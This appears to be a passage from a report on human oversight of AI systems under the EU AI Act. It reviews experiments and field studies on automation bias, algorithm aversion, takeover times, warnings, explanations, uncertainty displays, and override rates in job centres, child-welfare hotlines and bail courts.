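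Large language models present their advice in fluent paragraphs that include the reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o on six written cases. All the advice was sound for half of the physicians. For the others, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases.

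The first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. All the physicians had completed training in using AI and evaluating its output critically, and they were free to ignore the advice. The result suggests that an overseer who is qualified, trained and formally free to disagree, much as Article 26 envisages, can still be misled. The trial was small and had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the faulty advice made physicians perform worse than they would have with no advice.

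### People who reject good advice

Other medical experiments find the opposite. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions about chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, so even a fairly crude policy of deferring to it should have helped, but on average the predictions did not improve their diagnoses. They gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading and treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same image.

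Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They randomly assigned 50 American physicians to use either the usual reference works alone or those works plus GPT-4, which is now very outdated. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, with prompts written by the researchers, scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some of that gap may come from better prompts, but the physicians with GPT-4 evidently did not benefit from most of its accuracy.

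These doctors already override too much, so an oversight rule aimed at automation bias would not help them and could make their decisions worse. Laux and Ruschemeier's point that Article 14 names automation bias but omits the opposite bias looks more serious in light of these results.

### The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments to find the overall pattern. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and reported the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. They contained 370 comparisons.

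On average, humans and AI together did better than humans alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues report an effect size of −0.23 for this loss, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, which statisticians usually call small. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision. Tasks where they created something, such as a text, showed a small average gain, but it could have been due to chance, and far fewer studies tested such tasks.

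Within that average, combining humans and AI produced a gain of 0.46 when humans alone were better than AI alone, but a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment, on identifying bird species, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI's advice. A person who knows birds notices when the AI has confused two similar warblers. But if someone can barely tell fake reviews from real ones, she has no basis for choosing which of the AI's classifications to reject, so most of her overrides replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

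This finding counts against oversight of very accurate systems and agrees with the error-rate calculation, but it is less conclusive than it looks. In most of the experiments, people received advice and then gave an answer, which is the caseworker's task but not that of an operator with a stop button. Vaccaro and colleagues also measured average performance, whereas Article 14 is about risk. A radiologist who slightly lowers overall accuracy but catches the few errors that would kill someone may still be worth having, and an average over 370 comparisons can't show whether she catches them.

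### Why the results conflict

The findings on automation bias and on rejecting good advice are compatible, because the same person can produce both. Suppose a system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and an overseer follows it 70% of the time without being able to tell which outputs are wrong. She accepts 70 of its 100 errors and rejects 270 of its 900 correct answers. A researcher who plants errors and counts how many she accepts will report severe automation bias, while one who gives her only good advice will report algorithm aversion.

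In signal detection theory's terms, she lacks sensitivity. Green and Chen's participants seem to have lacked it too, as did the professionals in the Commission's experiment, whose choices without AI were no better than random picks.

The studies also measure different things under the name "automation bias". Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people follow an algorithm more than a human expert, while Dratsch and colleagues tested whether people perform worse when the algorithm's suggestion is wrong. If an algorithm's wrong suggestion badly misled radiologists, but a colleague's would have misled them just as badly, the first kind of study would find no automation bias and the second would find a lot. Article 14's definition does not depend on how people treat human advice, so the second kind of study is more relevant to an authority enforcing the article.

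Some of the variation comes from the task. Participants who get no feedback can't learn that the AI is better than they are, and the Commission's participants complained about the lack of feedback. People also seem readier to accept advice that agrees with their first impression, which would lead the same person to over-rely on the AI in some cases and reject its advice in others. These factors don't explain every difference. The physicians in the GPT-4 trial and those in the ChatGPT-4o trial were doing similar work, yet one group made too little use of good advice while the other was misled by bad advice. Quite possibly each group would have made both mistakes if its trial had tested for both.

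### Taking over from automation

So far the people in these experiments have had a recommendation in front of them and time to think. The duty to let overseers intervene or stop a system also covers people who watch automation run, and here the best evidence comes from driving. (EU vehicle-approval law, rather than Article 14 directly, governs automated cars.)

In 2018 a self-driving test car in the United States struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes when it alerted its operator to take over, 0.2 seconds before the collision.

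*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 129 studies. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to resume control after a request or a critical event, though the averages in individual experimental conditions ranged from under a second to almost 20 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 75 metres in 2.7 seconds.

Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and when the alert included a sound or vibration. They were slower if they were holding a phone or doing something else that occupied their eyes. They were faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. A driver who faces a first real emergency after months of uneventful automation will therefore probably be slower than the experimental averages.

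Average takeover times are a poor guide to safety, because the slowest drivers are the ones who crash. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let 26 drivers in a simulator take back control when they felt ready, with no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Merat, Jamson and colleagues found in *Transition to manual* (2014) that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking back control.

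The exact figures don't transfer to other systems. A driver can see the road, uses her skill every day and has one car to deal with. The operator at the water company may be watching forty pumping stations on a screen. Before doing anything useful, the operator has to work out which one has gone wrong and why, which could take minutes or an hour.

The order of events does transfer. The overseer has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, act and then regain stable control. Most takeover studies time only the later part, because the car or the scenario supplies the alarm. If the water company's software doesn't detect its own fault, there is no alarm, and the operator's delay includes all the time before she happens to look. If a provider advertises a stop button with a response time of half a second, that figure covers only the button and leaves out the time the overseer needs to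 notice the fault, understand it and act.

A provider should therefore compare how long the slower overseers need to get from the start of a fault to a safe state with how long the fault takes to cause serious harm. If pressure can burst a main in ninety seconds and operators need five minutes, the stop function can't prevent that harm, and the provider needs an automatic limit on pressure. If a fault would take a day to lower the reservoir noticeably, five minutes is fast enough. This comparison is fairly ordinary engineering. Article 14 doesn't expressly require it, although the "reaction timeframe" in the draft standard's headings may turn out to be something similar.

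### How far the laboratory resembles an office

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two. Participants had often never used the system before, knew that researchers were watching, and had little or nothing to lose. The bankers in the Commission's experiment earned €4.40 on average, and their decisions affected no real applicants. It is unclear which way these conditions bias the results. Real consequences might make people more careful, but real offices also have backlogs, managers who count overrides, and hundreds of similar cases a week, which might make them less careful.

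The high error rates in these experiments are a more definite problem. Dratsch and colleagues gave an initial set of correct suggestions and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, and Qazi and colleagues put errors into half of one group's cases. Researchers do this to get enough errors to measure how often people catch them. If a system were wrong 1% of the time, a radiologist would have to read thousands of images before researchers could estimate what share of its errors she catches.

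But people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had participants look for a target object in cluttered images, a little like baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If the same happens with AI advice, an overseer who catches 60% of planted errors in a trial may catch a much smaller share in use, when errors are rarer. She would probably also make fewer wrongful overrides, since people who rarely find anything become more reluctant to report it, so overall accuracy could rise or fall.

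This affects anyone who wants to use a trial as evidence of compliance. In the earlier example, twenty caseworkers each review fifty claims with five planted errors, and they catch 62% of the errors. They would probably catch a smaller share if the system erred once in a hundred claims. The office could make the trial more realistic by planting one error per hundred claims, but it would then need ten times as many claims to plant the same hundred errors.

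Experiments this short cannot test Bainbridge's worry that skills fade. The radiologists who caught some of the false suggestions had learned to read mammograms without AI. Only studies lasting years could show whether people who train with AI from the start will catch as many.

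## Experiments on training, explanations and interface design

Article 14 assumes that a provider can make people better overseers through information and design. Researchers have tried most of the obvious ways to do this, but they often use different measures of success.

On automation bias, Article 14(4) expressly requires only awareness. A caseworker in a benefits office might learn from a course that people trust AI systems too readily, but still detect no more of the system's errors. Even if she does detect more, her decisions may be no more accurate overall, because she may also reject good recommendations or replace a bad one with a mistake of her own. Gaube and colleagues do not include awareness among their three ways in which oversight can be effective: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and performing better with the system than the person or the system would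 alone.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 final-year school students in Estonia eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggested answers, half of which were wrong. In total, the students faced a wrong suggestion 144 times. They rejected it 69 times (48%), but found the right answer in only 22 of those cases (15% of the 144).

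### Warnings and training

Puppart and Aru tested whether a short text would help. They randomly chose 19 of the students to read about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it sensibly, while the others read only a general introduction. The extra reading took about three and a half minutes. It raised students' ratings of their own knowledge of how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not of its limitations.

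The students who read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 37% of the correct suggestions, compared with 19%, a statistically significant difference. At these rates, if ChatGPT had been wrong in 100 of 1,000 answers, the group with the longer text would have rejected about 7 more wrong answers and about 160 more correct ones than the other group. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it is a clear example of how teaching people to be cautious can do more harm than good by leading them to reject correct answers.

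Two experiments by Peters and Scharlau had similar results. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary by the German research programme behind them, reports that participants classified images with advice from an AI that got worse as the experiment went on. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to harm it, since a general call for suspicion does not help people tell good advice from bad.

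A simple reminder did better in one part of a larger experiment. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that was good or bad at random, and answered again. Some saw plain advice, while others saw advice that ended with a reminder to verify it, had its uncertain words highlighted, or argued for an answer without stating it. The table covers the logic questions when the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

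| Form of advice | Followed advice that was right | Rejected advice that was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 63% |

Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice, and it took hardly any extra time. It did not significantly improve that balance on the jar task, and none of the three changes significantly improved final accuracy on either task. Bo and colleagues made twelve comparisons of the balance, so one marginal improvement may be due to chance. They also doubt that the effect of a fixed reminder would last, because people learn to ignore a warning that appears every time.

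Some attempts at teaching succeed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. This is a change in behaviour, not just awareness, but more careful use doesn't guarantee better answers.

Warnings that identify where the system fails also seem to help. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, in which a short text explaining that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. For the benefits office, the equivalent warning would be "check claims with irregular incomes". Article 13 already requires providers to disclose such weaknesses, so showing them on the screen when a relevant claim comes up would take little extra work.

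Considerable over-reliance remains even after substantial training. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, faulty ChatGPT advice misled physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped somewhat. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. The cadets followed incorrect advice less than half as often (3.9% against 9.0%), but they were no less likely to disregard correct advice, the more common mistake in both groups. The academy selects its cadets as well as training them, so the comparison can't show that training caused the difference.

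Laux and Ruschemeier want providers to assess awareness of automation bias, and the cheapest way to do that is a questionnaire. But people are poor judges of their own reliance. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), the correlation between students' actual over-reliance and their recognition of it was 0.355, so one accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the other. On Bo and colleagues' logic questions, participants' confidence rose more after a wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than after a right one. Knowing about AI may even make this worse. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which AI-literate users overestimated their performance more than novices did. So when a provider has to prove compliance, a form on which caseworkers tick "I am aware of automation bias" is close to worthless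 as evidence that they catch errors.

### Explanations of individual outputs

An explanation should let an overseer check the system's reasoning as well as its conclusion, but a system can usually produce a plausible explanation for a wrong output too.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested this with tutors and lay people who made judgements about tutoring. Some had no AI advice, some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw highlighted passages, written reasoning or both. When the AI was wrong, participants with advice made more mistakes than those without it, whatever form the advice took. Of those who saw only the AI's answer, tutors were wrong in 66% of these cases and lay people in about 76%. Tutors generally did better than lay people, but not significantly so when the advice came with written reasoning alone.

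Conversation with a chatbot doesn't necessarily help either. In the first part of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants asked ChatGPT questions and could follow up on its answers. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times, and participants ended up agreeing with 9 of those answers. Their confidence in those 9 averaged 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 for correct answers they agreed with. The numbers are small, but an overseer who is confident in a wrong answer has little reason to check it again.

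Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with hospital clinicians, which included a deliberately biased model, also tested explanations. These were images showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model's prediction. The biased model reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without the images and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could have been due to chance. Clinicians could in principle have seen from the images that the model was relying on something irrelevant, but most evidently didn't.

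Explanations do help when checking one is much easier than doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues showed this in five maze studies with 731 participants, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Solving a large maze takes a while, but anyone can follow a highlighted route and see whether it runs into a wall. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the literature.

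In the benefits office, the payslip beside the income that the system read from it is an explanation of this kind, because the caseworker can check it in seconds. To check a paragraph about "an income pattern inconsistent with eligibility", she would have to work through the claim. References to sources have a similar advantage over explanations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier work in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while sources made people more likely to accept correct suggestions and less likely to accept incorrect ones. However, sources only help people who have time to open them.

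The more negative results should be read with caution, partly because many participants had no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies of explanations that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that resembled their work. Three of the nine did the same, and they found much weaker evidence of bias. Real caseworkers may therefore make better use of explanations than people paid by the task, but an hour-long experiment can't show whether caseworkers would still read the explanations after six months.

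### Displays of uncertainty

A system can also show how likely it is to be wrong, so that the overseer knows where to spend her time. The most promising recent result comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of these recommendations.

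One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light. The researchers produced the rating by averaging the assessments of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score measures how well they reasoned, not how many errors they caught, but it is much closer to the purpose of Article 14 than a measure of awareness.

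The trial tested both additions together, so it can't show which one worked. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because it gave physicians new evidence about the particular case. In signal detection terms, such evidence can improve sensitivity, whereas an overall accuracy figure can only make people more or less suspicious of all the advice. Checking the light takes almost no time, but running three more models on every case costs money. The danger is that physicians come to trust the light as they once trusted the advice. Six cases are too few to tell how they would behave after a thousand cases, or after the light first showed green for a fatal mistake.

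Bo and colleagues' highlighted words were much less useful. They made people reject more wrong advice, but participants took longer and rated all the advice as less accurate and less helpful. The highlighting marked words that GPT-4o considered improbable, and a model can be unsure of its wording but right about the content, or sure of its wording but wrong about the content. By contrast, *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that people who saw the AI's confidence in its suggestions became more likely to follow correct ones and less likely to follow incorrect ones. So a provider has to establish that its uncertainty figure tracks errors before showing it to anyone. The benefits system's "refuse, 0.82" would fail this test if the figure only reflected past refusals.

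### Deciding before seeing the advice

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that make people think before they can accept an answer. The best-known version hides the system's recommendation until the overseer has recorded her own.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), requiring participants to decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, which an office can't assume of all its caseworkers.

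Having people decide before they see the advice does not eliminate overreliance either. All participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered first, yet on the logic questions, those who saw plain advice still switched to a wrong suggestion more than half the time when it differed from their own answer. Some of these switches did no harm because the first answer was also wrong. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. It would have reached 62% if participants had always chosen the right answer when either their own or the suggested one was right.

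Slowing people down can also make them less accurate. Puppart and Aru found that students who took longer over wrong suggestions accepted fewer of them, but those who took longer over correct suggestions rejected more of them. These are only correlations, and the students who hesitated may simply have found the puzzles hard.

The main objection is that this takes more time. In Bo and colleagues' jar task, participants whose advice left out the final answer took almost twice as long, relative to their first attempt, as those given plain advice. A caseworker who decides each claim before seeing the recommendation also does all the work the system was supposed to save. If this added 15 minutes to each of 900 claims a week, the office would need 225 more hours of work a week, or about six more full-time staff.

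Hiding the recommendation on a random 5% of claims would be more realistic. It would take about 11 extra hours a week and give the office a set of independent human decisions to compare with the system's. It would also preserve some of the practice that Bainbridge thought operators lose. But it would do little about over-reliance on the other 95% unless the habit of thinking first carried over, and these experiments don't show that it does.

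### Planted errors

Airports have long used simulated threats to keep baggage screeners alert. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. This lets the airport measure how often each screener misses these images without putting anyone at risk.

Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues studied the psychology behind this in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007). Several attempts to stop people missing rare targets failed. Interrupting the search with short periods of retraining, in which targets were common and people received full feedback, did work. Afterwards people remained readier to report a target, even when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. The effect lasted only because the retraining was repeated, so an office would have to keep planting errors indefinitely.

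According to Wolfe and colleagues, rarity changes people's willingness to report a target, not their ability to see one. If planted errors reverse this change, overseers will catch more errors but also make more wrongful overrides. That trade-off is well worth making at an airport, where a false alarm means opening a suitcase. With a benefits system that is wrong in only 1% of claims, it could do more harm than good. In the earlier illustration, a caseworker who went from overriding cautiously to overriding readily raised the final error rate from 1.66% to 5.35%.

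An office that plants errors should therefore also plant correct recommendations, on claims where it knows the right answer. Otherwise, a caseworker who rejects every recommendation would get the best score. The office could address AESIA's concern about planting errors in live use by inventing the claimants and having the software withdraw their claims before any letter goes out.

Adding 18 invented claims a week to the office's 900, at 25 minutes each, would take 7.5 hours of staff time a week. If half of the invented claims carried wrong recommendations and caseworkers caught about 60% of those, a year's results would show the whole team's detection rate to within about four percentage points. The margin for each of the twelve caseworkers would be about fifteen points, which is too wide to base an appraisal on. Even so, the results would be far better evidence than a training certificate.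 Feedback on fake weapons keeps baggage screeners alert, but feedback on invented claims may not keep caseworkers as alert, because a benefits claim takes much longer to judge than a suitcase.

### What overseers want from an interface

Small obstacles in an interface can discourage people from correcting errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. A provider therefore encourages automation bias if its interface lets people accept a recommendation with one click but makes them fill in a form with six boxes to override it.

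Faas and colleagues asked overseers what would help them. In their 2025 co-design workshops, 12 participants tried to oversee an AI that graded student tests, then discussed what had gone wrong and built paper models of a better interface. All of them had graded before, and one said the layout of the answers had caused a return to old grading habits.

Participants wanted a clear account of their role, to understand how the AI reached its grades, to feel that their work mattered, and to have contact with other people. Two groups left out the "accept" button for individual tests because it encouraged them to regrade each one. One group separated finding errors from fixing them. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers so that they could focus on a few, such as those from students just below the pass mark or those the AI had graded with low confidence.

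This is consistent with the argument for reviewing only flagged decisions, but that approach works only if the right decisions are flagged. Participants expected the AI to do worst on unusual answers and on those with no points or full points, but nobody tested whether it did. A benefits office also could not simply remove the "accept" button if the law requires a person to decide each claim.

One participant felt guilty about lowering marks, while another found it satisfying to save students from an unfair fail. Overseers with these feelings will tend to correct scores that are too low and leave scores that are too high. That may suit a benefits office that considers wrongful refusals worse than wrongful payments, but it would be dangerous in a system used to decide who is fit to fly a plane.

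Faas and colleagues combined these findings with a psychological model of good work and drew up twelve points for designers to consider. The model holds that a job should be stimulating, give people mastery and autonomy, connect them with others and make tolerable demands. Some of the twelve points conflict. Participants liked the idea of treating the AI as a colleague, and one group designed it as a penguin that danced when a student had written a good answer. But Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI could encourage bias and over-reliance, so a feature that makes the job more pleasant may also make oversight worse. The workshops can't settle such conflicts because they produced paper models and did not measure whether anyone using them would catch more errors.

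## Oversight observed in public offices, courts and hospitals

Researchers have also studied overseers at work, under pressures that experiments mostly leave out. They can count how often overseers override a system and sometimes find out what happened afterwards, but they rarely know for certain which decisions were right.

None of the systems in these studies was subject to Article 14, and several were American. But most of the overseers had to judge whether an output was wrong and depart from it if so, which the article assumes people can do.

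### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

In 2014, Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three "profiles" according to how employable they seemed. Software calculated the profile from 24 answers. It took eight from existing records, such as age and length of unemployment, and a counsellor entered the other sixteen during an interview. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. About a third of the unemployed landed in the third profile, which in practice offered most of them nothing. (The formula was a hand-written points system, so it probably wouldn't count as AI under the Act, but the counsellor's position was much like the benefits caseworker's.)

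Counsellors could change the profiling result. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that 49.3% of counsellors did so at least once, but that counsellors changed only 0.58% of all profiles. In a later count, the share of changed profiles was still below 4%.

Staff at Polish job centres rarely overrode the system's profiles, even though many centres were dissatisfied with profiling. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites an official evaluation in which 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. AlgorithmWatch attributes the rarity of overrides mostly to lack of time, but also to fear of repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned the decision.

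Both explanations fit the working conditions. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. Accepting the profile required no further work, but a counsellor who changed it had to type a justification. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded all such changes, which the ministry could then inspect.

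The 0.58% also leaves out some of the counsellors' influence. The form listed 22 reasons why somebody might struggle to find work, but not homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people whose main problem was having no address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the score. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe such practices as working around the algorithm without openly correcting it. If a counsellor picks answers to get the profile she wants, the log records that she agreed with the software.

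Nobody can say how many of the counsellors' open changes to profiles were right, because a profile was not really an estimate of anyone's chance of finding work. The ministry had adjusted the scoring so that set shares of the unemployed fell into each profile. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, with single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to land in the third profile. Counsellors changed so few profiles that they can't have corrected much of this. The government decided to scrap the system by December 2019, after the constitutional court had ruled against the way it regulated the use of personal data.

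### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, departed from their system's output much more often. They decide whether a report of neglect or abuse needs an investigation. Starting in August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20 that a statistical model calculated from county records about the family. When the model put a child among those most likely to be removed from home, the software labelled the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without one.

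A fault that came to light some time after the launch had been feeding wrong values into the model, often zeros where a family did have a record. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate.

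Workers declined to investigate 34% of the cases labelled mandatory, and 43% of those where the label was wrong. They also reacted to scores that were too low. Among cases shown a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. This appears to have been good judgement, because more than half of the underscored families they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

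The workers may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. The county's records still held the correct values, so a worker who gave the score little weight and relied on the call and the records would have produced much the same pattern. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the values behind each score. Instead, the workers compensated for it case by case, apparently without knowing it existed. In the terms of Article 14(4), they were good at disregarding outputs but poor at detecting an anomaly in the system.

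They also compensated better for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. When the score was too high, they investigated noticeably fewer cases only in the top range. Their judgement therefore did more to protect children from missed dangers than to protect families from needless investigations.

The recalculated score is still the model's estimate, and the county does not expect workers to follow it every time, since they may learn things from a call that no record contains. Overriding a correct score is therefore not necessarily wrong. But workers using the tool do seem to have made better decisions than workers without it. The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the launch, while the share of investigations that led to no services fell from 63% to 56%.

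### Bail decisions in Kentucky

American judges decide whether a defendant can go home before trial and on what terms, such as paying a deposit. Many receive a risk score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Kentucky made such scores mandatory in 2011. In the following months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, described in The Intercept (2020). By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, which Stevenson attributed to judges returning to their previous habits.

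The judges may have had good reasons for the change, such as learning where the score was unreliable. But the change is a problem for anyone who wants to use a trial at launch to prove compliance. A trial in Kentucky's first few months would have been a badly misleading guide to how judges would use the scores four years later.

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that Kentucky's judges overrode the tool's low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The call workers in Allegheny County showed no comparable racial difference in their willingness to follow the score. An authority should break override rates down by group, because an overall rate can hide a difference like Kentucky's.

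### Whether bail judges' overrides beat the algorithm

The best evidence on whether people are right when they override an algorithm in practice comes from a large mid-Atlantic US city. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided there between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, detaining 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and releasing 54% of those it recommended detaining.

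These overrides are hard to judge because a judge may release more people than the algorithm would simply because she accepts more risk, which is a difference in policy rather than a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore hold the release rate constant. If a judge releases 80% of her defendants, they compare her with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. If more of her released defendants miss court or get arrested than those the algorithm would release, she has chosen worse than the algorithm.

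This comparison includes defendants whom the algorithm would have released but the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. However, the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, according to who was on shift, and some judges were much more lenient than others. Angelova and colleagues therefore used the results of the lenient judges, who released nearly everyone with a low score, to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved.

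In one study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10%, about six people, did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random ones. At the same release rate, judges' overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and in similar cases, but they differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After one of them heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, that judge's release rate for other defendants fell by as much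 as 12 percentage points, according to a graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

A deployer couldn't have picked out the good judges from their CVs. They had similar experience and political affiliations to the others, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Article 26 requires overseers to have the necessary competence, and this study suggests that an office can only find out who has it by measuring the results of their overrides.

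The finding has limits. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything that wasn't in the algorithm's data. A hotline worker who has just spoken to a child's teacher knows much more. Bail judges in that city also have an unusually narrow legal task, which is to release most people while keeping misconduct low. A caseworker in a benefits office may have to decide what counts as exceptional hardship, and there is often no single outcome by which to judge her decision.

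### Override rates as a measure

A national authority could easily collect override rates if the system logs both the recommendation and the decision. Suppose it compares two benefits offices that use the same system. In each, the system gets 30 of 1,000 claims wrong, and caseworkers override 20 recommendations, or 2%.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 20 | 20 |
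| Overrides that correct an error | 18 | 2 |
| Wrongful overrides | 2 | 18 |
| Errors that caseworkers miss | 12 | 28 |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 14 | 46 |

Office A cuts the number of wrong decisions by more than half and Office B increases it by about half, but the authority would see the same 2% in both.

It could tell the two offices apart by re-examining the 20 overrides in each, which might take a senior caseworker a day or two. Checking accepted recommendations takes much longer to show a difference. A 5% sample would be 49 claims, with an average of 0.6 errors in Office A and 1.4 in Office B, so the office would have to keep sampling for months. It still needs to, because the errors that nobody overrode are the ones that reach claimants.

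Override rates may also be low for different reasons in different offices. The system may be so accurate that there is little to override. The overseer may have stopped looking, or may look but have no time to work out what is wrong. She may also be sure the recommendation is wrong but be afraid to reject it. An office can test some of these explanations. If the system is accurate, re-examining accepted recommendations will turn up few errors. If workload is the cause, overrides should become more common in quiet weeks. If fear is the cause, they should become more common once managers stop counting them in appraisals.

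High override rates are no more reassuring. The bail judges overrode nearly one recommendation in five, and mostly made outcomes worse. Angelova and colleagues cite a similar finding that managers who often overrode a hiring system's recommendations hired worse employees. If an authority set a minimum override rate, it would probably get more wrongful overrides, because the easiest way to meet the minimum is to reject recommendations more or less at random.

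The rate at which people follow recommendations can also change when the system doesn't. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct changed little. Someone who saw only the pre-election figures might have concluded that the algorithm had improved or that the judges had grown complacent.

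### Pressure on overseers

The election result suggests that fear of blame affects overrides. If a judge releases a defendant against the algorithm's recommendation and he then commits a violent crime, his file will show that she ignored a warning, whereas nobody will find out if she detains someone who would have behaved well.

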